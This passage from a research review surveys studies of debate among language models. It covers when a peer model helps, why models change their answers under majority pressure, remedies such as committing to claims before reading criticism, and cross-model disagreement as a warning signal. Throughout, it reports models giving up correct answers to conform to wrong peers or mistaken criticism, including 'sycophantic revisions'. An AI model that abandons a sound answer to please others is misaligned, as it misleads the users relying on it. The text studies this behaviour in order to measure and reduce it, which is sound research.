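*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, June 2026), a companion study, looks at the direction of each change in answer. It counts any revision that ends in a wrong answer as harmful, even if the earlier answer was also wrong. The table compares a panel of copies of one model with a panel in which a different model, answering honestly, replaces one copy.

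| Receiver, peer and test | Harmful share of revisions | Harmful revisions, as a share of all answers | Corrections, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, MATH-hard | 89% → 35% | 11.0% → 14.8% | 1.3% → 27.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, MATH-hard | 74% → 59% | 13.2% → 12.1% | 4.7% → 8.5% |
| Llama-1B, Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 84% → 75% | 32.0% → 32.1% | 6.1% → 10.8% |

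The harmful share fell in all three settings, mainly because the peer prompted many more corrections. The number of harmful revisions hardly changed for GPT-4.1 and Llama-1B and rose for Llama-70B. A different peer therefore helped the receivers adopt right answers but did not make them much better at avoiding wrong ones.

The corrections affected Llama-70B's final accuracy, which was 71.1% with the peer and 41.8% among copies. GPT-4.1 finished at 81.4% with the peer, compared with 74.8% among copies, and Llama-1B at 43.7%, compared with 40.1%. The June and November papers report identical accuracy for GPT-4.1 alongside GPT-OSS-120B in every round, so they evidently share runs and do not independently confirm each other.

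A misleading peer can reverse the gain and leave the receivers less accurate than they would have been among copies of themselves.

### When the peer is weaker overall

A model can often adopt a peer's right answers and still gain little accuracy overall. On 300 questions from MuSiQue, a test in which each answer requires combining several facts, Gemma-3-12B read answers from Qwen-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma corrected its answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% when both were wrong. But Gemma's net gain was only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 5.0.

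The reason is that corrections and corruptions nearly cancelled out. Compared with the panel of copies, Qwen's presence raised the rate of recovery by 9.7 points and the rate of corruption by 9.3. The cases in which exactly one of the two models was right explain most of this:

| First answers | Share of cases | How often Gemma changed sides | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only Qwen right | 10.7% | 62.5% | +6.7 points |
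| Only Gemma right | 21.8% | 23.7% | −5.2 points |

Gemma had twice as many chances to be misled as to be corrected. It avoided a loss because it was more than twice as likely to accept a right answer from Qwen as to abandon its own right answer for a wrong one. The counting model behind the neutrality theorem doesn't include this selectivity, so it predicts a loss whenever the peer is weaker.

These cases also show that a weaker peer can help on individual questions. In the three mathematics comparisons with a weaker peer, that peer alone was right in 3.1% to 7.4% of cases. The receivers corrected their answers in only 15% to 37% of those cases, gaining 1.1 to 2.4 points, and lost up to 1 point through corruption. Negative peer advantage means that the receiver alone is right more often than the peer alone is, so any benefit depends on how well the receiver can tell a right answer from a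 wrong one.

### Transfer or combination of abilities

Debate could raise accuracy by transfer, in which one model already has the right answer and the others adopt it, or by combination, in which the panel combines abilities that no single member has all of. Only combination gives a reason to run a debate instead of using the strongest member alone.

Nilayam and colleagues conclude that transfer dominates in their panels. For five panels, they compared the accuracy of the majority answer with the peer's own accuracy and with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. Each figure below is the highest value from any round.

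| Mixed panel | Peer among its own copies | Peer in the mixed panel | Majority of the mixed panel | At least one member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Llama-70B, one GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 80.4% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| Two Gemini-2.5-Flash, one GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87.4% |
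| Two Llama-1B, one Gemma-2B | 61.0% | 61.0% | 48.0% | 71.0% |

No panel's majority beat the peer's best score in that panel, although at least one member had the right answer on 4.7% to 23.0% more of the questions. By the last round, the panels got 6.9% to 30.0% of all questions wrong even though at least one member had initially answered them correctly. They got 1.0% to 2.6% right that no member had initially solved. If the gains came mainly from combination, the second figure should be larger.

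The comparison inside the panel is stricter than it looks, however, because the peer also improves during the debate. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.0% to 82.7% when it debated two copies of Gemini, so a majority that only matched it there would still beat GPT-4.1 among its own copies by 6.8 points. Gemini, the stronger model in that panel, scored at most 81.6% among its own copies. Three of the five panels beat their stronger model's score among its own copies, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These margins are small, but the panels may be combining the models' strengths to some extent.

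Nilayam and colleagues also tried to create variety without a second model, by giving three copies of Gemma-3-12B different instructions and sampling settings. At least one copy was right at first on 70.0% of the questions, compared with 67.8% for identical copies, but the majority answer was never right on more than 63.7%. This is only weak evidence against variety, because the new settings had lowered the copies' average first-answer accuracy from 67.8% to 60.3%. Debate then raised the majority's accuracy by about 3 points, but barely changed it for the identical copies.

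Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found a similar drop in accuracy when they assigned personas to copies of 23 open models, most of them small. The drop was largest in teams with nearly identical personas and smaller in teams with very different ones, so the personas themselves seem to cause it.

Their tests of mixed teams give better evidence that combining different models helps, although voting helped more than debate. They formed 80 teams of three different models and compared three rounds of debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Across four tests, accuracy averaged 88.4% with debate and 89.4% with voting. Accuracy mostly rose with the members' ability, from 75.6% for teams of weak models to 93.7% for teams of strong ones. But in 19 combinations of team and test, a team without strong models beat its best member's single answer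 by at least 10 points after debate. In those cases, the average improvement was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

Only part of that improvement comes from mixing models. Voting over nine answers from the same model raised single models' average score on the MMLU questions from 69.9% to 76.8%. Still, the result suggests that several weak models can compensate for each other's mistakes without seeing each other's answers.

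Other comparisons also find that mixing models adds little by itself. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that panels of different models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best same-model panel. *PACE* (2026) notes that Heter-MAD, the random mix of two models, scored lower on average in its AgentVerse version than AgentVerse debate with GPT-4o-mini alone.

Pappu and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can combine their knowledge, using exercises where each of four agents held a different part of the expert information. On the ranking tasks, the teams' errors were 50% to 113% above the expert baseline. Telling the teams who knew what made little difference on two survival exercises, but on a task about choosing a student president it reduced the excess error from 66% to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise, and the models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, but the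 result suggests that agents can combine their knowledge when they know whose to use.

Overall accuracy can also hide different strengths. In Song's code and document reviews, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than every other model on code but lower than every other model on tutorials. The scores combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a reason for users to measure peer advantage separately for each kind of task.

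### Asking the stronger model directly

If transfer explains most of the gain, the natural alternative to debate is to ask the peer alone. Nilayam and colleagues compared the two for the nine pairs with positive peer advantage, including the later runs with Qwen-7B. A full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one answer from the peer. Even in the debate's best round, the majority answer beat the peer's single answer in only three of the nine pairs.

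Debate does not save calls to the stronger model either, because the peer writes five of the 15 responses. Measuring peer advantage requires questions with known answers, and the user could use those same questions to find out which model to ask. Debate could still be worthwhile if different models are stronger on different questions. Nilayam and colleagues did not compare debate with repeated samples from the stronger model, or with a system that learns which model to use for each question.

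Results from more recent models are similar in code review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft and wrote the final program without being able to run it. The table shows how many final programs passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
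| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts. Only the remaining 5.2 points, or six problems, can come from having a different reviewer, and some of that gain may be due to Claude being better at programming. At least one of Claude's corrections only removed formatting that had kept the test software from reading the program.

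GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts fixed 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. This loss is larger than any that Nilayam and colleagues found with an honest weaker peer, probably because the stronger model in their debates decided whether to change its own answer, while here the weaker model wrote the final version. Xiang and colleagues noticed in a few examples that harmful reviews tended to replace a working solution instead of repairing a detail, but they did not count how often this happened.

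No pairing beat Claude alone, which cost $0.23 per problem. A GPT-5.5 draft with Claude's review cost $0.44 and passed slightly fewer tests.

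## Studies of why models change their answers in a discussion

A model may change its answer during a debate because it read a better argument, because several peers disagreed with it, or by chance, since models often answer differently when asked the same question again. Counting changed answers does not separate these causes.

Researchers have several ways to tell apart the reasons a model changes its answer. They can ask the model to answer again without showing it any peers' answers, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. They can write the peers' messages themselves and vary only the number of opponents. In a live debate, they can track each agent's answer from round to round and compare the number of changes from wrong to right with the number from right to wrong.

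### Right answers lost in live debates

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked answers through debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from strongest to weakest on all three tests. Groups of three debated for two rounds. The researchers used 100 questions per test and repeated each run five times. The table shows majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for six of the ten groups.

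| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
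| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across the seven mixed groups, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 combinations of group and test, including all seven on CommonsenseQA. Debate was more harmful when a weaker model replaced one of the members. Three Llamas lost an average of 3.9 points by debating, but two Llamas and a Mistral lost 7.7. Replacing one of three GPTs with Mistral turned an average change of almost zero into a loss of 1.5 points. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single result.

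Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and this continued in the second round. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence. However, a right answer that no other agent gives is more likely to be a lucky guess on a hard question, and the agent might have dropped it without any pressure. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no condition without peers.

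### Changes that happen without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added that condition in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of the disputed questions, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time.

| Condition | Answers changed | Average accuracy |
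| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | – | 36.9% |
| Reconsidering without peers | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Seeing the peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

More than half of the gain in accuracy came from reconsidering without peers.

To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of these, the copy switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasons. Of these switches, 349 were from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 were from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 were from one wrong answer to another. Some of the switches may still be due to chance, because an unstable answer can survive a single recheck.

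How often a model changes its answers depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' answers. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% without seeing peers' answers but only 47.8% after seeing them, so they seem to have made it more stable.

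Better individual answers did not produce a better group decision. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote scored 76.2% at first and 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning, which took 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. This agrees with the comparison by Bertalanič and Fortuna, in which separate self-correction did at least as well as debate between copies.

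### The number of opponents

Hao and colleagues also varied the peers' answers directly. They chose 250 questions on which a copy of GPT-4o had kept a wrong answer when it reconsidered alone. They then showed it four peer answers without reasons, so it could respond only to which answers the peers gave and how many gave each one. The copy reached the right answer 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were.

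Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared the effects of right and wrong majorities on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, read short statements from six simulated peers and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
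| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) |
| Wrong answers changed to right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) |

Compared with the mixed condition, unanimous wrong peers raised corruption (abandoning a right answer) by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised recovery (correcting a wrong one) by 18.8. These increases exaggerate the asymmetry because the right answer already had the most votes in the mixed condition, which held corruption down and pushed recovery up. Under unanimous peers, the gap between the two rates is 11.4 points. This gap varies by model: Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how many it can correct.

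The GPT-4o debates appear to show the opposite, since recovery was more likely than corruption (33.1% compared with 24.4%) once Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported the first answer. The choice of cases in their table may partly explain this. The table covers copies that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, and for wrong first answers it includes only cases where at least one peer was right.

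| Peers who shared the copy's first answer | Right answers changed to a peer's wrong answer | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of four | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% |

A copy with no supporters was somewhat easier to mislead than to correct, as in the experiment with unanimous peers, but a copy with at least one supporter was easier to correct. The first row is based on fewer than 300 cases, and its columns are not exactly comparable because some of the peers who opposed a wrong answer were also wrong.

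Agreement can also make existing mistakes more alike. When all six simulated peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong changed to match it. If a program then uses agreement as evidence of correctness, these answers will look more reliable than they did before the discussion.

Peers' titles influenced models less than the number of peers who agreed, and they swayed models toward both right and wrong answers. Qu and colleagues gave some peers labels such as "team leader". As the number of labelled peers grew from one to five, models moved toward those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

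### How a group stays wrong

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), models solved logic puzzles about players who are knights, knaves or spies. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Most teams had three agents, drawn from models such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The agents discussed one player's role at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

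Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority, having given the same wrong answer themselves, switched to the right one in 34.4% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and 3.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in one of its teams. These three figures therefore measure how often a model corrects a mistake it shares with its teammates. Part of the difference between the two groups is probably due to difficulty, since a role that most agents infer correctly is likely to be easy.

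Even so, the share of four-player puzzles solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% after discussion, and the share for eight-player puzzles rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents worked through the players on their own, and a stronger model settled ties, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the exchange of arguments.

In the logic puzzles, the final share of correct roles was 8.5 points higher when the first answers had no clear majority, after adjusting for factors such as puzzle size and initial accuracy. *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that partial disagreement delays premature consensus. An agent has less reason to conform when no majority has formed, but the logic puzzle result is only a correlation.

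Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, offers a simple model of when a group ends up wrong. Let *p* be the share of agents that start with the right answer, and μ the share of the wrong agents that hold the most common wrong answer. If every agent adopts the most common answer in the group, the right answer wins only when

*p* > μ(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > μ / (1 + μ).

For a discussion to favor the right answer, more than half of the group must start out right if the wrong agents all make the same mistake, but a quarter is enough if they spread evenly over three wrong options. Hu measured how concentrated the wrong answers were (μ) in small open models and found an average of 0.61, which gives a threshold of 38%, or 37% after a small adjustment for confidence. In simulated group discussions, the outcome changed from mostly wrong to mostly right near this threshold.

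On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups of agents in which most started with a wrong answer reached the right consensus at most 32% of the time, compared with at least 71% for groups in which most started with the right one. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not help. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%. The agents exchanged only answers and sometimes confidence scores, so these results describe majority pressure without arguments.

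### What reasons add

Peers' arguments, even wrong ones, influence models beyond the effect of the number of peers. Hao and colleagues presented the right answer to each model as its own earlier answer, showed it a single peer with a fixed wrong answer, and varied only the text accompanying the peer's answer. The assigned answer matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

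| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible explanation, though the explanations were longer than the other messages. General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, so models differ in how well they recognise an empty argument. The cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates would be lower in ordinary debates.

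In the five-copy debates, 487 answers changed only after a copy had read its peers' reasoning. Of these, 146 changed from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so reading the reasoning did not correct more answers than it spoiled. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 68.4% of the time when it saw only the other answers, and 95.9% of the time when it also saw the reasoning.

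Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate each argument in the logic debates. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, while the others usually did so less than 55% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 may have given higher ratings to arguments that reached the right answer. If so, part of this difference arises simply because agents that adopt right answers end with right answers.

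### Noticing a problem and fixing it

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) distinguish between a model doubting its answer and finding a better one. They count any change of answer as a detection, and a change to a wrong answer as a miscorrection. They tested five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, on mathematics and science questions. The models either debated copies of themselves or reviewed their own answers alone.

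Across 14 settings, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. How often models changed their answers varied much more. In debates on MATH-hard, GPT-4.1 changed its answer at 9.2% of opportunities and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 1.3%, although their initial accuracy was similar (75.9% and 79.4%).

Accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. In the debates Nilayam and colleagues ran on AIME competition problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Their conclusion that extra agents or rounds cannot improve accuracy while most changed answers are wrong therefore does not follow.

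The miscorrection rate also includes right answers that became wrong. The researchers state that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for Llama-3.2-1B. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42% to 33% during debate, which could hardly have happened if nearly all of its changes had started from wrong answers. The 53% to 94% range is therefore better evidence of how often revisions end in a wrong answer than of how often models notice a mistake and fail to fix it.

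Disagreement can make a model reconsider, but to fix an error the model often needs a peer to supply the right answer. In the experiment with four peer answers, copies of GPT-4o almost never reached the right answer when no peer had given it.

### Why blocking only the harmful changes is hard

Ideally, a system would accept every recovery and reject every corruption. Hu argues that this is as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right, because only a change from a right answer can be a corruption. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched when three peers chose the opposite. To block this change, a filter would have needed some sign that the first answer was correct.

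The argument is true by definition, so its practical value depends on how well signals from a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu tested models' stated confidence, the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and their internal activations. Across six families of mostly small open models, the best signal of correctness had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. Size helped little beyond 7 billion parameters. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.78 with 7 billion parameters and 0.81 with 72 billion. A classifier based on the models' written reasons for revising had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing.

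Editing the models' internal activations did not selectively prevent harmful revisions either. Hu strengthened or weakened the pattern of activity associated with right answers. Moderate changes had nearly the same effect on harmful and beneficial revisions. Strong changes suppressed more of the harmful revisions in one small model, but also many of the beneficial ones.

An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy. Suppose it blocks 60% of corruptions and 20% of recoveries, which is roughly what a signal with an AUROC of 0.78 allows. If a debate produces 70 corruptions and 30 recoveries, the filter blocks 42 corruptions and 6 recoveries, so accuracy rises. If the debate produces 20 corruptions and 80 recoveries, the filter blocks 12 corruptions and 16 recoveries, so accuracy falls. A user therefore needs to know how common each kind of change is before adding a filter.

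### Remedies at the moment of revision

Telling models to value accuracy has little effect. Wynn and colleagues told their agents to maximise a payoff that they would earn only for right answers. The agents did not change right answers to wrong ones significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

Other instructions reduced corruption but usually reduced recovery too.

| Remedy | Corruption | Recovery |
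| --- | --- | --- |
| Give step-by-step reasoning with each answer (Qu and colleagues) | 63.9% → 36.5% | Lower |
| Reflect once more after reading peers (Qu and colleagues) | 63.9% → 41.2% | 52.7% → 33.4% |
| Encourage independence in the fifth of cases most likely to conform (Hao and colleagues) | 1.4 points lower | 2.1 points lower |

The corruption figures from Qu and colleagues are for peers that were unanimously wrong, and the recovery figures are for peers that were unanimously right. Written reasoning seems to have helped models defend their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reflection mostly made them return to that answer. In the test by Hao and colleagues, the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to apply it only to right answers at high risk, accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The instruction could prevent conformity,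 but without the key the researchers could not limit it to the harmful cases.

Avoiding a unanimous panel also reduces corruption. Hu found about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions when the peers were unanimously wrong as when they were mixed. But a user can't know in advance whether a unanimous panel is wrong, and breaking up one that is right removes useful pressure. Evidence on the effect of correct peers is mixed. According to the overview in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), even a few right answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but on multiple-choice questions one correct peer increased it in most of the models tested.

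A more promising remedy is to have the model state, before it sees any criticism, what would justify changing its answer. Hu tried this in a small test with Qwen2.5-7B. The model revised its answers just as often as before, but it later judged that about 37% of 76 harmful revisions had broken its commitment.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five recent Gemini models list their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence in each. When criticized, the models were supposed to keep well-supported claims unless a specific objection survived a check. Of 100 reviews of reports and calculations, 75 paired a sound draft with mistaken criticism, and 25 paired a flawed draft with a valid correction.

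| | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 12.0% | 92% |

Most of the benefit comes from the timing, since the models used the same record and rule in both cases. The fall in valid fixes amounts to one draft. However, the criticism came from simulated users, and much of the mistaken criticism in these experiments was a brief objection without evidence. A peer model that argues for a specific wrong answer may be harder to resist.

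The method helped less on a harder test with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints about exam questions. Each model's score was the average of the share of mistaken hints it resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. Across four models, scores rose from 57–72% to 63–79%. This is consistent with the limit Hu describes, because the models' records could be no better than their knowledge of the answers.

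In one experiment, agents tested their code before a reviewer challenged it, which gave them firmer evidence to record. Without a record, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 16.7% of the working requirements that the reviewer wrongly criticised, and with a record it broke none. The rate also fell for the other three models, and the share of programs that passed all their tests rose for three of the four models.

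## Tests of disagreement as a warning that an answer is wrong

A second model can be useful even if neither model revises its answer. When the two models disagree, a user or a program can treat the first model's answer as suspect and decide what to do next. The warning itself can't corrupt a correct answer, but it works only if the models disagree more often when the first model is wrong than when it is right.

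Checking the first model's own confidence takes less computation than running a second model. A program can read the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer, or sample several answers and see whether they match. Both methods catch questions on which the model is guessing, but they miss confident errors. A model that has learned that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 gives that date a high probability and repeats it in every sample, as it would a correct date.

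### Reading one model's answer with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. As a language model reads a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the answer is to the verifier:

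cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the verifier's probability for each token that the first model wrote. The lowest possible value is 1, for an answer that the verifier would have written with certainty. Cross-model entropy measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whichever token the first model wrote there:

cross-model entropy = average over positions of −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all possible tokens).

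Suppose the first model answers "in 1942", which splits into the tokens "in", "19" and "42", and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.02. The cross-model perplexity is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02)^(−1/3) = 4.1. If the first model had written "in 1941" and the verifier gave "41" a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.1. The cross-model entropy is the same for both answers, because they differ only in the last token and the verifier's uncertainty about that token doesn't depend on which one the first model wrote. Entropy is more useful when the verifier can't identify the correct year either. If it gave four different years a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy at that position would be ln 4 = 1.39, compared with about 0.2 when it gives "41" a probability of 0.95.

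Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models from five families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3) on up to 2,000 questions per test. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy. The largest improvement came from two models of similar size. The perplexity of OLMo-3-7B's answers under Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy had 0.503, no better than guessing.

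The table shows average AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was over 5 points more accurate than the first model. The models answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA with and without a passage to read.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
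| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten answers by the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The cross-model measures clearly beat the first model's own entropy only on MMLU. On trivia questions without a passage, its own entropy did slightly better than either of them. The results with a passage may partly reflect formatting, since Llama-3-8B scored 43% with the passage and 67% without it. Answers were limited to eight tokens, so some "errors" may be right answers that were cut off.

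On GSM8K, scoring only the final number worked less well than scoring the whole solution, even though a solution can run to 256 tokens and averaging over all of them can hide one wrong number. In a test with eight pairs, the average AUROC was 0.618 for the final number and 0.663 for the whole solution. The verifier reaches the final number after reading the reasoning that leads to it, so a wrong number may look like the natural conclusion.

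The methods in the last two rows of the table need more computation because a model has to write further answers. To compare answers, the verifier solves the problem without seeing the first model's reasoning, which may explain the AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K. But in many of these pairs, the verifier was far more accurate than the first model. For example, Llama-3.2-1B solved 37% of the problems and Qwen2.5-7B solved 90%, so a user who already had Qwen's answer would do better to use it than to treat it as a warning. Asking the verifier directly whether an answer was correct took little computation but was nearly useless, with an average AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60.

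### Whether the verifier has to be better or different

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity worked about as well when the verifier was 6 points more accurate than the first model as when it was 47 points more accurate. On TriviaQA with a passage, it tended to work better when the accuracy gap was larger (a correlation of 0.63), while GSM8K showed no clear relation. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal on MMLU comes from differences in training, since models from different families make different confident errors.

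Their own results give little support to this explanation. Two of the small models had verifiers from both their own family and another, and each time the verifier from the same family gave the better signal. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 0.841 with the larger Qwen model and 0.749 with Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.817 with the larger Llama model and 0.786 with Qwen2.5-7B.

Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier less accurate than the first model. The signal can fail even when the two are about equally accurate. When Qwen2.5-7B was the verifier for Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than guessing, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy.

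### Combining disagreement within and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use both kinds of signal. They sample answers from the model under test and from several others, then measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They split uncertainty into two parts:

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

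cross-model uncertainty = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to the other models' answers.

If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its self-similarity is 1 and its within-model uncertainty is 0. If the average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, the cross-model uncertainty is 0.6, and so is the total. When the two parts are added, self-similarity cancels out, leaving

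total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity to the other models' answers.

The total therefore measures only disagreement with other models. A model's inconsistency still raises the total indirectly, because answers that differ from one another cannot all match the other models' answers.

The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of ten tasks. Both methods used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, CoQA consists of questions in a conversation, and WMT16 is translation from German. The last two columns show accuracy after the model declines to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty.

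| Task | AUROC, within-model | AUROC, total | Accuracy, within-model | Accuracy, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| WMT16 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

HotpotQA provides the best evidence of a benefit. The AUROC gains on CoQA and WMT16 are nearly as large, but the models were right on over 90% of those questions, so each figure depends on fewer than ten wrong answers per model. Across all the tasks, cross-model uncertainty was most informative when within-model uncertainty was low, which is when a model's own signals miss its confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model uncertainty than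 right ones.

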